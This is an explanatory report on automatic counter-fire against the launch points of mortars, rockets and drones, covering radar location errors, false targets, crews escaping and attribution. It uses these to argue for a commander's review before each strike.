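# Automatic counter-attack on the launch point of incoming fire, and the case for a commander's review first

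## What an automatic counter-attack on a launch point is

Counter-fire is fire aimed at weapons that are firing, or have just fired, at one's own side. In a typical case, a mortar crew sets up in a yard in a town and fires several rounds at a military base a few kilometres away. A weapon-locating radar at the base tracks the rounds in flight and uses their path to calculate where they will land and where they were fired from. Military texts call the launch point the point of origin. Software converts it to a map coordinate and sends that to an artillery battery as a target. The battery aims a gun at the yard and fires.

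An automatic counter-attack is counter-fire at a launch point located by a sensor that goes ahead unless a person stops it, or with no person able to stop it. Under a commander's review, a person with authority to refuse the particular strike decides whether to allow it before anyone fires. The case for review is that a radar track does not show whether the mortar is still at the launch point or whether a family is at home in the house next to it.

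The gap exists because mortars, howitzers and rocket launchers are indirect-fire weapons, which throw a projectile in an arc, over hills or buildings, at a target the crew usually cannot see. The people under fire cannot see the crew either. A battery that fires back at a mortar therefore often has only a calculated position, whereas a soldier who shoots back at a rifleman in a window has at least seen the window.

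### Before the enemy fires, and after

The military uses "counter-fire" more broadly than in the case of the mortar in the yard. The U.S. Army's *Field Artillery Target Acquisition* (2015), a manual for the units that run these radars, defines it as fire intended to destroy, neutralise or suppress enemy indirect-fire weapons, and classifies it by timing.

Proactive counter-fire happens before the enemy fires. Staff officers work out where enemy guns are likely to be, watch those areas, and strike the guns or what they depend on, such as ammunition stores, forward observers and drone launch sites. The Army describes this as "nothing more than targeting". It starts during the planning of an operation, so there is time to gather intelligence on each target.

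Reactive counter-fire answers an attack while it is going on or immediately afterwards. Gonzalez (2024), in *Counterfire at the Corps and Division*, an article by an artillery major at Fort Sill, the U.S. Army's artillery school, treats it as a sum. The time needed to acquire the target and deliver the shells has to be shorter than the time the enemy needs to move away:

acquisition time + delivery time < displacement time

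Suppose, for illustration, that a mortar crew can be gone three minutes after the radar detects its first round. If detection and processing take thirty seconds, and loading, aiming and the flight of the shells take ninety, one minute remains for everything else, including any human decision. The pressure to automate arises because the shells must land before the crew leaves, and a commander's review adds to the time needed.

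Armies have already shortened the path from radar to gun. The U.S. Army manual describes a "quickfire channel", in which a radar can send its detections straight to a battery's fire-control computer. This does not by itself make the strike automatic. Units that use the channel must set up controls to ensure clearance of fire, which is the check before firing that a strike will not hit friendly forces, aircraft or protected people and places.

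Automatic counter-attack belongs wholly to the reactive side, and from here on "counter-fire" means the reply to fire that has already come.

### Interception: the same radars, a different target

Interception destroys an incoming projectile in the air without attacking the place it came from. Machines have done this with little human involvement for years, and few governments object. The defences that the United States built for its bases in Iraq show why letting a machine shoot down a mortar round does not justify letting it fire back at the mortar.

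These systems are called C-RAM, for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar. Commanders in Iraq asked for them in June 2004. According to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a report by the Pentagon's test office for fiscal year 2006, the warning equipment reached Iraq in February 2005 and the gun in May. The gun is a land version of the Navy's Phalanx, which protects ships against missiles. *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012) describes how the system detects a shell, sounds a loud alarm that gives soldiers a few seconds to take cover, and then fires a burst of several hundred 20mm rounds that detonates the shell in the air. *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* (Rider, 2008) dates the first interception to March 2006 and the hundredth to late March 2008.

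People keep a role in this, though accounts of it differ. Kenney describes a human operator "certifying the target", which sounds like approval of each engagement. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes a looser arrangement. Brian Hall of the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff explained at the meeting that the commander decides when to switch the system on, supervises it while it runs, and can switch it off at any time. Other participants asked whether engagements at such speed leave anyone enough time to intervene. The reply was that the system operates only for limited periods, which does not directly address whether anyone could intervene in time.

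Still, automatic interception is widely accepted for good reasons, including how little time there is to respond. A mortar round is in the air for seconds and can't be intercepted after it lands. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can run automatically under human supervision, for attacks on bases and vehicles that come too fast for a person to respond.

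The nature of the target matters more. A mortar round in flight is only a weapon, with no occupants, and it will not become a civilian object before the interceptor reaches it. The remaining danger is to aircraft and people underneath, and C-RAM's designers tried to reduce both risks. Hall said at the 2016 meeting that the computer receives constant updates on civilian and friendly flight paths and sets "engagement zones" accordingly. The gun's rounds destroy themselves if they miss. Rider reports that the system automatically aborted some engagements because friendly aircraft were too close. A speaker at the meeting said that no incident of harm to bystanders had come to light in eleven years, though that testimony came from people with inside knowledge of the programme. By contrast, a second speaker said that Iron Dome, the Israeli rocket defence, had at times mistaken friendly aircraft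 for threats.

Hardly any of this applies to a counter-attack on the launch point, because the target is ground where people may be standing. C-RAM's bullets burst in the air to spare people below, whereas an artillery shell fired at a launch point has to do its damage there. The time limit also differs, because counter-fire cannot stop the round that triggered it. It can only prevent later rounds or attacks, and how much it helps depends on whether the mortar is still in place. A counter-attack on the wrong yard can kill people there, while an interceptor that misses usually leaves the defenders no worse off than if they had not fired it.

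C-RAM kept intercepting a projectile separate from responding to its launch point. Its sensors included the Army's and Marines' own counter-fire radars, so a single detection could serve both purposes. But Rider notes that the programme listed "Intercept" and "Respond" as separate headings, and the *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)* report describes a different output for each. The gun gave the base commander a way to attack the projectile in flight "without causing collateral damage or aircraft fratricide". The commander also received the launch point as information for choosing "the best lethal or non-lethal response". That response did not have to be a shell. In Rider's article, the programme's director credits the system's data with helping soldiers to "kill or capture" the attackers, which can mean sending a patrol.

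### Four degrees of automation

"Automatic" can describe systems that give a person quite different roles in firing a gun. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if nobody acts in time.

| Degree | What a person does | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Receives the launch point and decides whether and how to attack it | No strike |
| Human approval | Accepts or rejects a strike that software has prepared | No strike |
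| Human veto | Watches, and can cancel a strike that is under way | The strike goes ahead |
| Full automation | Switches the system on beforehand, and cannot stop a particular strike | The strike goes ahead |

Automatic counter-attack includes both systems that fire unless a human vetoes the shot and fully automated systems. With either kind, a shell can hit a launch point without anyone having decided to fire that particular shell.

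Scharre and Horowitz use three common terms for human control of a machine. A machine that stops and waits for human input has a "human in the loop"; one that works alone while a person monitors it and can intervene has a "human on the loop"; one that a person cannot interrupt has the "human out of the loop". Human decision and human approval both fall under "in the loop", but this report names them separately because of automation bias. An officer who receives a finished proposal, with the gun already chosen and the coordinate filled in, may accept it without checking it enough.

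The line between veto and full automation is less clear than it looks in the table. If an officer has four seconds to cancel a strike and no picture of the launch point, they have no basis for deciding whether to press the cancel button. The question that participants asked the C-RAM speaker in 2016 is more pressing here, because the strike hits a target on the ground.

This report follows the ICRC position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, in defining an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such a system strikes when sensor data match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. In automatic counter-attack, the profile is a trajectory, and the person who switches the system on does not know which yard, roof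 or roadside the next trajectory will lead back to. The definition covers fully automatic systems. It also covers systems that let a person veto a strike, because it includes supervised weapons such as the close-in guns on ships. It excludes software that only advises a person, and therefore excludes systems that strike only with human approval.

Not everyone accepts such a broad category. Scharre and Horowitz argue that a definition that includes large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because the worry is about future ones. Hall called C-RAM "semi-autonomous". Alan Schuller, a military professor at the U.S. Naval War College, thought it was futile to look for a line between "automated" and "autonomous". At the same meeting, he proposed asking instead whether one can reasonably trace the machine's action back to a human decision to attack that target or class of target.

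Under Schuller's test, a commander who orders "return fire on any mortar that shells this base" might have decided enough by choosing a class of target, provided the commander can reasonably predict that the system will comply with the law. But the system fires at a calculated position, and whether the mortar is at that position varies from one strike to the next.

### Who counts as the commander

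In a commander's review, the commander is whoever has the authority to order or refuse a strike, and need not be senior. U.S. Army doctrine makes the "supported commander", whose troops the artillery protects, responsible for counter-fire, while a fire support officer advises and carries it out. Gonzalez favours a dedicated counter-fire headquarters that receives every radar detection and has full authority to decide whether the guns fire. On a base with C-RAM, the base commander chose the response.

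A radar operator who forwards a coordinate is not a commander in this sense, even if they watch the screen closely. An officer who switches a system on in the morning has not carried out a commander's review either, because there is not yet a particular strike to review.

Legal duties depend on function in much the same way. Some rules on precautions bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC adds that people who carry out attacks must also determine whether those attacks are lawful. Humans can give technical tasks to a machine but remain responsible for the legal judgement.

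### The legal terms, and why defence is no exemption

The rules come from international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. An enemy mortar qualifies by its nature, while a yard qualifies only through its location, use or intended use. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and reduce civilian harm.

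These rules all apply to attacks, and counter-fire is an attack even when the other side fired first and the aim is to make it stop. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The rules therefore bind a battery that shells a yard in reply to a mortar exactly as they would if it had fired first. The enemy's fire is evidence that a weapon was at the launch point, but it does not excuse anyone from the remaining checks.

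The definition also applies "in whatever territory conducted", according to the ICRC casebook, so it covers a counter-attack on a launch point on a state's own soil. A state that has not joined the Protocol, or that is fighting an armed group rather than another state, has little extra freedom, because customary law contains parallel rules on the conduct of hostilities for both kinds of conflict.

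The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict* cautions against relying on Article 49 alone to define an attack, because the notion also appears in Geneva Law, the branch that protects people in the power of a party to the conflict. This complication makes no difference for artillery fire at an enemy position.

Automation makes it unclear when the attack begins. If an officer activates a counter-fire system at dawn and it shells a yard at noon, the attack might have begun at either time. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because people must make the legal assessment and, with an autonomous weapon, can only make it before then. The officer would then have to assess in advance every strike the system might carry out within its range while it is on. The ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ.

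## How sensors work out where a projectile was fired from

A weapon-locating radar picks up a mortar bomb only once the bomb has climbed above the rooftops or hills. The radar needs a clear line of sight to the projectile but not to the weapon, so it can find a crew hidden in a walled yard. However, it calculates the launch point partly from things it has not measured.

### From the search fence back to the ground

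The U.S. Army manual on target acquisition describes five steps for two older American radars, the AN/TPQ-36 and AN/TPQ-37 (Q-36 and Q-37 for short).

1. The radar sweeps a row of beams along the skyline. This is the search fence, and a projectile rising from the ground beyond it has to pass through.
2. When something crosses the fence, the software measures its speed, range, bearing and elevation, predicts where it will be a moment later, and sends a beam there to verify the detection.
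3. The software checks that the object is on a ballistic path, the curve an object follows when only gravity and the air act on it. It rejects anything else.
4. Further beams track the projectile. A reading counts in full only if the object turns up close to its predicted position, within 75 metres in range and about one degree in bearing. The Q-36 generally needs between 3 and 15 such readings, which take three to five seconds. The Q-37 tracks for five to eight seconds.
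5. The computer extends the tracked path backwards to the launch point and forwards to the expected point of impact.

The newer AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53), which the Army bought to replace both, scans each part of the sky often enough to build a track from repeated sweeps, so it doesn't need the separate verification beam. It can watch a 90-degree sector, or rotate to cover the full circle with somewhat less range and accuracy. It still finds the launch point by extending the path back to the ground.

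### What the computer has to assume

Extending a path backwards requires a model of how the projectile flew before the radar picked it up. In simplified form, its velocity changes according to this equation:

rate of change of v = g − k |v − w| (v − w)

Here v is the projectile's velocity, g is gravity, w is the wind, and k is a drag factor that depends on air density and the projectile's size, shape and mass. The last term is drag, which grows with the square of the speed through the air. The computer runs the equation backwards in time until the path meets the ground.

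The track supplies v, and gravity is known. The drag factor and the wind must come from other sources, such as an estimate of the projectile's type and weather data. If the software mistakes a rocket for a mortar bomb, it may trace the path back with the wrong drag. Rockets are also harder to trace because the motor pushes them during the first part of the flight, and the equation above has no term for thrust. That may be one reason the Army's accuracy limits for the Q-37 allow twice as much error at short range for a rocket launcher as for a cannon.

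Errors also grow with the length of the stretch the radar did not track. If the radar picks up a bomb one kilometre from the mortar and misjudges its direction by one degree, the calculated path will miss the mortar by about 17 metres. The calculation of the point of impact covers much more of the flight, so its error is much larger. The Army expects the Q-53 to place a launch point within about 30 metres half the time at ranges up to 10 kilometres, but gives its typical error for the point of impact as 250 metres or 2% of range.

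The computer also needs to know where to stop. The radar does not measure the height of the ground at the launch point, so the software takes it from a digital terrain map, or an operator enters it by hand. If that height is wrong, the calculated point slides along the flight path. For a short stretch of nearly straight flight, the shift is:

horizontal shift = height error ÷ tan(angle of flight)

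A mortar bomb leaves the tube steeply, so at 70 degrees a height error of 20 metres shifts the estimated launch point by only about 7 metres. A rocket fired at 20 degrees travels farther horizontally for each metre it climbs, so the same error shifts its estimated launch point by about 55 metres.

Errors can be much larger without a terrain map. In the Army's example, the computer starts with a ground height of 1,000 feet when the weapon is at 1,500. That 500-foot difference would shift the calculated launch point by about 55 metres for a path at 70 degrees to the ground, and by more than 400 metres for one at 20. The computer traces the path back past the weapon's true position to the lower height, so the calculated point is behind the weapon.

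Even with a good map, the problem remains in towns. The Army warns in its advice on choosing radar sites that its terrain data leave out buildings. If a crew launches a rocket at 20 degrees from a roof ten metres up, and the computer takes the street as ground level, the calculated launch point will be about 27 metres too far back, which can place it at the next house.

A bearing error shifts the estimated launch point sideways, and the shift grows with distance. An error of 2 milliradians, roughly a tenth of a degree, shifts the estimate by 30 metres when the launch point is 15 kilometres away (15,000 × 0.002) and by 60 metres when it is 30 kilometres away.

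Tracking more rounds reduces only some of these errors. If the errors are random and independent, averaging the estimates from four rounds fired by the same mortar halves the typical error. But a misaligned antenna or a wrong terrain height shifts every round's calculated origin the same way, so averaging does not reduce that error.

Averaging can also introduce error. The Army manual describes a function, on by default, that merges a new detection with a stored one if the two are within 200 metres of each other. This stops duplicates from filling the radar's memory. But if two crews fire from positions 150 metres apart, the merged point could fall between them, where nobody fired. Operators can switch the function off to distinguish weapons that are close together.

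### How far off the estimate is likely to be

The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, or CEP. For a radar, it is the radius of the circle around the true launch point that contains half of the estimates. The CEP alone does not measure how far outside the circle the other half fall.

To say more, one has to assume how the errors are spread. The standard assumption is that they are circular and normal: they follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ, in every direction, centred on the true point. The chance that an estimate lies within a distance r is then 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²). Setting this to one half gives a CEP of about 1.18σ, and the formula becomes:

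P(within r) = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

If the CEP is 50 metres, the chance that the estimate lies within 100 metres of the mortar is 1 − 2^(−4), or about 94%, so the radar has almost certainly found the right neighbourhood. The chance that it lies within 20 metres is only 1 − 2^(−0.16), or about 10%, so the radar has probably not identified the yard the mortar was fired from.

Fifty metres is a realistic figure, since it is the Army's published CEP for the Q-53 against mortars at ranges up to 10 kilometres when the radar covers the full circle. The table gives other figures from the same 2015 manual. Each is a fixed distance or a percentage of range, and the last column shows whichever is larger at 10 kilometres.

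| Radar | Weapon located | Published 50% error | At 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-36 and Q-37 | Cannon | 35 m or 0.35% of range | 35 m |
| Q-36 and Q-37 | Long-range rocket | 70 m or 0.4% | 70 m |
| Q-53, 90-degree sector | Mortar, cannon or rocket | 30 m or 0.3% | 30 m |
| Q-53, full circle | Mortar | 50 m or 0.5% | 50 m |
| Q-53, full circle | Cannon or rocket | 75 m or 1% | 100 m |
| Q-50, a small short-range radar | 120 mm mortar | 50 m | 50 m |
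| Q-50 | 122 mm rocket | 100 m or 3.5% | 350 m |

Even with the best accuracy figure here, 30 metres, the estimate falls within 20 metres of the weapon only about 27% of the time. The shells fired in reply then scatter around the estimate, which adds a second error.

These are design figures, and the Q-53 mostly met them when the Army tested it in Arizona in June 2015. *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015), from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, found that the radar met its accuracy requirements in every condition except when artillery fired in volleys while it watched a 90-degree sector.

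There is also reason to doubt the formula's predictions, at least for large errors. For the Q-36 and Q-37, the Army also publishes a 90% limit, which says that nine in ten estimates of a cannon's position should fall within 90 metres at short range. With a CEP of 35 metres, the formula would put nine in ten within 64 metres and only about one in a hundred beyond 90, where the Army's limits allow one in ten. These limits are ceilings, and a radar may do better, but whoever set them did not assume that large errors would be as rare as the formula predicts.

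Test data suggest the same. In *Tackling Complex Problems*, Avery and Shaw analysed the Q-53's first operational test, in 2014, for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. The location errors were lopsided, with a few very large ones, and a lognormal curve fitted them much better than a normal one. The CEP formula already implies some lopsidedness, because a distance cannot be less than zero, so this comparison does not test it directly. But a lognormal curve has a longer tail than the formula does, so the formula is a reasonable guide to typical errors but probably underestimates how often rare, large ones occur, and those are the errors most likely to land a shell on people who had nothing to do with the attack.

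### Missed shots

Radar often fails to detect a shot at all. *Target Acquisition and IEW Systems*, an appendix to an older American manual, gives the Q-36 at least a 90% chance of locating a mortar between 3 and 18 kilometres away, within the central 60 degrees of its search area. For a mortar only 750 metres away, the chance falls to 45%. For cannon between 3 and 14.5 kilometres away, it is at least 70%. The Army designed the newer Q-53 to locate at least 85% of weapons within its listed ranges.

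Crews fired 2,873 projectiles in the 2014 test, which showed that detection depends heavily on firing angle and range. Avery and Shaw found that, with the radar covering the full circle, the chance of detecting a single artillery shell fired at 30 degrees dropped sharply once the gun was about 12 kilometres away. Shells fired at 60 degrees remained easy to detect at much longer ranges. Shallow shots are harder to detect because they stay close to the ground, where terrain can hide them, and spend less time in the radar's view. They are also harder to trace back because of the terrain-height problem.

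The radar can also miss projectiles when several weapons fire at once. In the 2015 test, three mortars fired together at one target, and the Q-53's detection rate fell well below the 85% required for single shots. DOT&E suggests that the radar may have classified several bombs close together as one large object, such as an aircraft, and discarded it. The Army had not set a requirement for detecting volley fire, although it is a standard artillery technique. A separate software fault caused terrain errors in 18 of 188 missions, so some projectiles passed under the radar's beams. The Army was already testing a fix.

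The radar is sometimes off because its beam gives away its position. The Army advises crews not to transmit for more than two minutes at a stretch when the enemy can detect radar signals. Crews try to switch it on when they expect fire.

A missed shot leaves an enemy crew unanswered. It does not cause a strike on the wrong place.

### Targets that are not there

A false target is a launch point that the radar reports when nobody has fired. The software may have misclassified an aircraft as a shell, another transmitter may have caused interference, or the cause may be unknown.

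In the Q-53 radar's 2014 test, DOT&E counted an average of 20 false targets per 12 hours of operation in the normal 90-degree mode, 32 in a short-range version of that mode and 7 in the full-circle mode. The Army's limit was one. After software changes, the rates fell to 0.7, 6.6 and 0.5 in the 2015 test, according to DOT&E's summary. The short-range mode still far exceeded the limit and once produced 23 false targets in less than two hours. Near an airfield, the normal mode's rate rose to 6 per 12 hours. The Army planned further software updates, so these numbers may not describe the radar now.

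The limit of one false target per 12 hours allows two a day for a radar that runs around the clock, and the Army was already moving to a looser limit of one per 6 hours, or four a day. An artillery headquarters that checks each report can tolerate that many. But if guns fired automatically at every reported launch point, a radar working within the looser limit could cause them to shell four places a day from which nobody had fired.

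A single radar report also deserves less trust when the enemy fires less often, even if the radar works equally well. Suppose a radar reports two false targets a day and catches every real launch. About one report in eleven is false on a day when the enemy fires from twenty places, but half are false when the enemy fires from only two.

DOT&E found that operators cannot tell when a target is false if the radar reports it as a normal one, and warned that units could end up "firing at non-enemy locations". Whoever reviews the strike therefore needs information from a source other than the radar, even if it is only a report that shells have landed.

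The radar can also misidentify a real weapon. The Q-53 labels a projectile a mortar bomb unless it has evidence otherwise, so in 2015 it correctly identified every mortar fired singly but often labelled rockets and artillery as mortars. Commanders choose the type and amount of return fire partly based on what they think they are shooting at.

### Drones, cruise missiles and guided rockets

All of this assumes that the projectile follows a ballistic path. A drone or cruise missile has an engine and wings, and its guidance system can steer it along the way. Suppose a drone takes off north of a town, flies around it and approaches a base from the east. Extending the last few kilometres of its path backwards gives a line to the east that doesn't lead to the launch point.

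The radars described here are built to ignore such aircraft. Their software discards paths that are not ballistic, and the older ones also discard objects that move too slowly. The Q-37 tracks an approaching object only if its ground speed is at least 130 metres per second, and many small drones fly far slower. The method therefore usually gives no launch point for a drone, which is safer than giving a wrong one. The false targets near the airfield suggest that the filter sometimes fails.

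Radar can sometimes trace a guided rocket back to its launch point. This works if the radar tracks the rocket while it climbs on a ballistic path, before it starts to steer. If the rocket changes course before or during the tracked stretch, the calculation extends a path the rocket did not fly, and the launch point it gives may be wrong.

Other methods can still find where a drone came from. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats using Radars* (2022) lists an aerial vehicle's origin among the things a radar track can help estimate, depending on the equipment, the terrain and the algorithm. The simplest method is to track the drone from take-off, which requires a radar with a view of the launch site or the area close to it. The track records where the drone has been, with gaps wherever it flew behind a hill.

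### Listening and looking

Acoustic sensors do not depend on the flight path because they pick up the sound of the launch itself. The Army manual describes a system of three to five arrays with four microphones each. The sound reaches each microphone in an array at a slightly different time, and these differences give the direction it came from. The launch point is where the directions from several arrays cross. The sensors transmit nothing, so the enemy cannot find them by their signals as it can a radar.

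Acoustic arrays can misplace a launch point because sound travels slowly and wind carries it sideways. The bang of a mortar five kilometres away takes about 15 seconds to arrive. In that time, a crosswind of 5 metres per second carries the sound more than 70 metres, and the estimated launch point shifts with it unless the software corrects for the wind. A one-degree error in direction adds nearly 90 metres of error at the same distance. In 2015 the U.S. Army judged that acoustic arrays could not locate a weapon accurately enough for artillery to fire at it, though they could indicate where to point a radar. They remain in use, and the U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Marine Artillery Sensor Operations* (2021) covers them as part of a sensor section's work.

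Radar and microphones produce a coordinate, while a camera on a drone or tethered balloon can show what is there, such as a mortar, an empty yard, or a family in the house next door. The Army manual recommends using drones to "confirm or deny radar acquisitions". A drone overhead can show that a target is false or that the weapon is in the next yard.

A camera can check a suspected launch point only if it is close enough to see it. If a drone is already circling nearby, a check may take seconds. If it has to fly ten kilometres at 30 metres per second, it arrives more than five minutes later, and the crew may have moved by then. Trees, roofs, smoke and low cloud can also block the view. A picture of an empty yard could mean either that the radar was wrong or that the crew has already left.

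## Why the launch point may not lead to those responsible

Even if the radar locates the launch point exactly, the coordinate gives only the mortar's position when it fired. The mortar and its crew may have left by the time the return shells land. The coordinate also does not identify the crew or whoever ordered them to fire.

How much it matters who was behind an attack depends on the purpose of the return fire. If the aim is only to stop the attack, the battery has to hit the mortar or its crew, and it does not need to know who the crew are. If the aim is to punish the attack or deter the next one, the battery has to know who was behind it in order to hurt them. Returning fire across a border or ceasefire line can start a war if it is aimed at the wrong party or answers a shot fired by accident.

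### How far the crew can get

A rough calculation shows how quickly a launch point goes out of date:

distance from launch point = speed × (time since the last shot − time needed to pack up)

Time is measured from the last shot because each new round from the same point shows that the weapon is still there. A truck-mounted rocket launcher needs almost no packing up. A mortar crew on foot has to take the weapon apart and carry it, or leave it behind. The table shows how far each can get once they set off.

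| Time since leaving | Person walking at 5 km/h | Truck at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 83 m | 500 m |
| 2 minutes | 167 m | 1 km |
| 3 minutes | 250 m | 1.5 km |
| 5 minutes | 417 m | 2.5 km |
| 10 minutes | 833 m | 5 km |

These are upper limits at those speeds, since roads bend and people have to walk around houses. The radar doesn't show which way the crew went, so after three minutes the walker could be anywhere in a circle of about 20 hectares, and the truck anywhere in one of about 7 square kilometres. A battery with only the coordinate can aim only at the centre of the circle, which the crew has left.

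In the earlier example, skipping a one-minute review helps only against crews that leave between two and three minutes after the radar detects the round. Without the review, the return fire lands two minutes after detection, when a truck that drove off at once is a kilometre away. With the review, it lands a minute later, when the truck is 1.5 kilometres away, so it misses in both cases. A crew that needs five minutes to take apart a heavy mortar is still there either way.

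The people who launch a drone may have left the launch point before the defenders locate it. A drone flying at 60 km/h takes ten minutes to travel ten kilometres. If the defenders first notice it when it arrives, the truck that launched it could already be five kilometres away.

### Timers and remote launch

The crew may have left the launch point before the weapon fired, so calculating that point does not always locate them. *Israeli Artillery Shelling Since the IDF Withdrawal*, a chapter of a 2007 Human Rights Watch report on the fighting around Gaza, shows that Palestinian armed groups needed only a few minutes to set up a launcher, fire a rocket at Israel and dismantle the launcher. Sometimes they stayed nearby to remove it, but at other times they set a timer and left before the rocket fired.

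A lawyer in the Israeli army told Human Rights Watch in June 2006 that the army often learned where rockets had come from only "after they land and the people [responsible] are long gone". The army was then defending its practice of shelling launch sites, so the lawyer had little reason to exaggerate how often the crews escaped. However, the lawyer gave no figure, and Human Rights Watch does not say what share of the rockets had timers.

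A timer lets a rocket crew escape return fire, however quickly it comes. If the crew sets the timer for thirty minutes and walks away, it is 2.5 kilometres from the launcher when the rocket takes off, which is the first moment there is anything to detect.

By the time a counter-attack arrives, other people may be at the launcher. From mid-July 2006, according to Human Rights Watch, the Israeli army repeatedly fired guided missiles at people who came to retrieve launchers after the rockets had gone. In a number of these cases, the people killed while retrieving them were boys. The organisation accepts that someone who retrieves a launcher may, depending on the circumstances, be taking a direct part in the fighting and so be open to attack. But a person standing beside a launcher five minutes after it fired could be a crew member, a boy sent to fetch it, or a resident who came out to see what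 had happened. Even an attacker who can see and aim at a particular person, as in these strikes, may not know why that person is there.

A radio link can separate the crew from the weapon as completely as a timer does, while leaving the crew in control. Regular armed forces now use remotely operated launchers too. The U.S. Marine Corps' NMESIS launcher fires anti-ship missiles from a truck with no cab, which Marines drive and operate by remote control. Return fire that hits the truck will destroy an expensive weapon but probably leave its operators unharmed.

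### When the launcher itself is worth hitting

An officer who favours quick return fire can fairly answer that the launcher is a target as well as the crew, because it can fire again. If it has several tubes and some are still loaded, it may do so within seconds, even with nobody beside it. Destroying it takes a weapon from the enemy even if the crew has left, and with an uncrewed launcher there may be nobody close enough to be hurt.

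Timers strengthen this argument in one respect. A crew that has set a timer and left cannot carry the launcher away when the rocket fires, so the launcher is almost certainly still at the launch point when the first return shells land. Return fire is therefore more likely to hit the weapon, even though it is useless against the crew.

The value of the strike then depends on what remains at the launch point. A truck with ten loaded rockets is a threat, but an empty metal rail may be worth very little to either side. If the crew waits nearby and dismantles its launcher within minutes, there may be nothing left. The radar cannot distinguish between these situations. A later section discusses whether the law allows an attack on a site that is already empty.

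The argument also applies only to the launcher. It gives no reason to treat a person at the launch point as an enemy, and one operation in 2025 put people at several launch points who apparently did not know that anything would be launched from there.

### Drivers who did not know what they were carrying

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked military airfields deep inside Russia with drones that took off from trucks parked nearby. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, Ukrainian operatives smuggled about 150 small drones and 300 explosive charges into Russia, hid the drones in wooden cabins, and loaded the cabins onto ordinary cargo trucks. Russian drivers then delivered the cabins. According to The Insider's *Court frees drivers whose trucks were used in Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb attacks* (2026), the drones were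 in the cabin roofs, and officers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, activated them remotely once the trucks were near the airfields.

Mikhail Ryumin, one of the five drivers, was dozing in his cab by the roadside in the Ivanovo region when a bang woke him. His wife told the Russian news site Mediazona (*Caught in the web*, 2025) that he saw a frightened rat run across the cab and thought it had caused the noise, then looked up and saw drones. He phoned her to say the drones were coming from his truck, and she told him to call the police. She was defending a husband in prison, but other evidence supports her account, with one complication.

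Ukrinform's *Zelensky on Spiderweb operation* reports that Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, told the American broadcaster ABC that the drivers "didn't know anything". A colleague of two of the drivers told Mediazona that he had hauled similar cabins for almost eight years and that they came sealed, so a driver could not look inside. An article in Lawfare adds that container drivers very commonly do not know what they are hauling, and that the drones were under a false top, which a quick inspection would probably have missed.

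However, one driver reportedly did see the drones. RBC-Ukraine's *WSJ uncovers new details of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb* (2025), which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, says that he accidentally shifted the roof of a cabin and found them. He called Artem Tymofeyev, the Ukrainian who had hired the drivers and was coordinating the operation inside Russia, who told him that these were hunting cabins and the drones were for tracking animals. The driver put the roof back, sent a photograph to show it, and drove on. If this is right, Zelensky's statement is too sweeping, because one driver knew he was carrying drones, though he may not have known they were weapons.

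The best evidence comes from Russian prosecutors, who had no obvious reason to be lenient. Investigators had accused the four surviving drivers of terrorism and held them for more than a year, and the case file ran to over 90 volumes. In September 2026 a deputy of Russia's prosecutor general refused to approve the indictment because, as The Insider reports, investigators had found no direct evidence of guilt and the circumstantial evidence was too weak for a trial. A Moscow court released the men on 16 September. Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026) notes that the case remains open and that the drivers have to stay in Moscow for further questioning. The investigators have challenged the prosecutors' decision. Nothing made public so far shows that any of the drivers knew about the attack, though this does not prove that they were innocent.

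The people who did know were far from the trucks. Tymofeyev and his wife had left for Kazakhstan a few days earlier, according to RBC-Ukraine, and the equipment on the drones allowed operators to control them from Kyiv. Anyone who traced a drone back to its truck, even with perfect accuracy, would have found a hired driver. In the Irkutsk region, a local news channel reported that truckers at the rest stop threw stones at the drones as they came out of the trailer, so a shell aimed at that launch point could have killed people trying to stop the attack.

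There was also a military reason to hit that truck. Mediazona describes a video from Irkutsk in which drones are still taking off while a bystander films. A strike in those minutes might have stopped the remaining drones from launching and saved some aircraft. Whether that would have justified the likely deaths depends on how many drones remained and how many people stood around the truck, which someone would have had to check.

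### Which side fired

A party to a conflict is the state or armed group on whose behalf people fight. An officer usually works out which party fired from a launch point by checking a map of who holds which ground. This works where the front line is stable and one side controls everything behind it. Neither condition held on the border between Turkey and Syria in 2012.

On 3 October a mortar attack from Syria killed five civilians in the Turkish border town of Akçakale, and Turkey fired back. The prime minister's office said that Turkish forces had hit "places in Syria identified by radar" and called the attack a provocation by the Syrian regime, according to UNHCR's *Turkey says attacks Syria targets after deadly mortar attack*. The radar may well have located the firing positions correctly, but it could not have shown that the regime was behind the attack.

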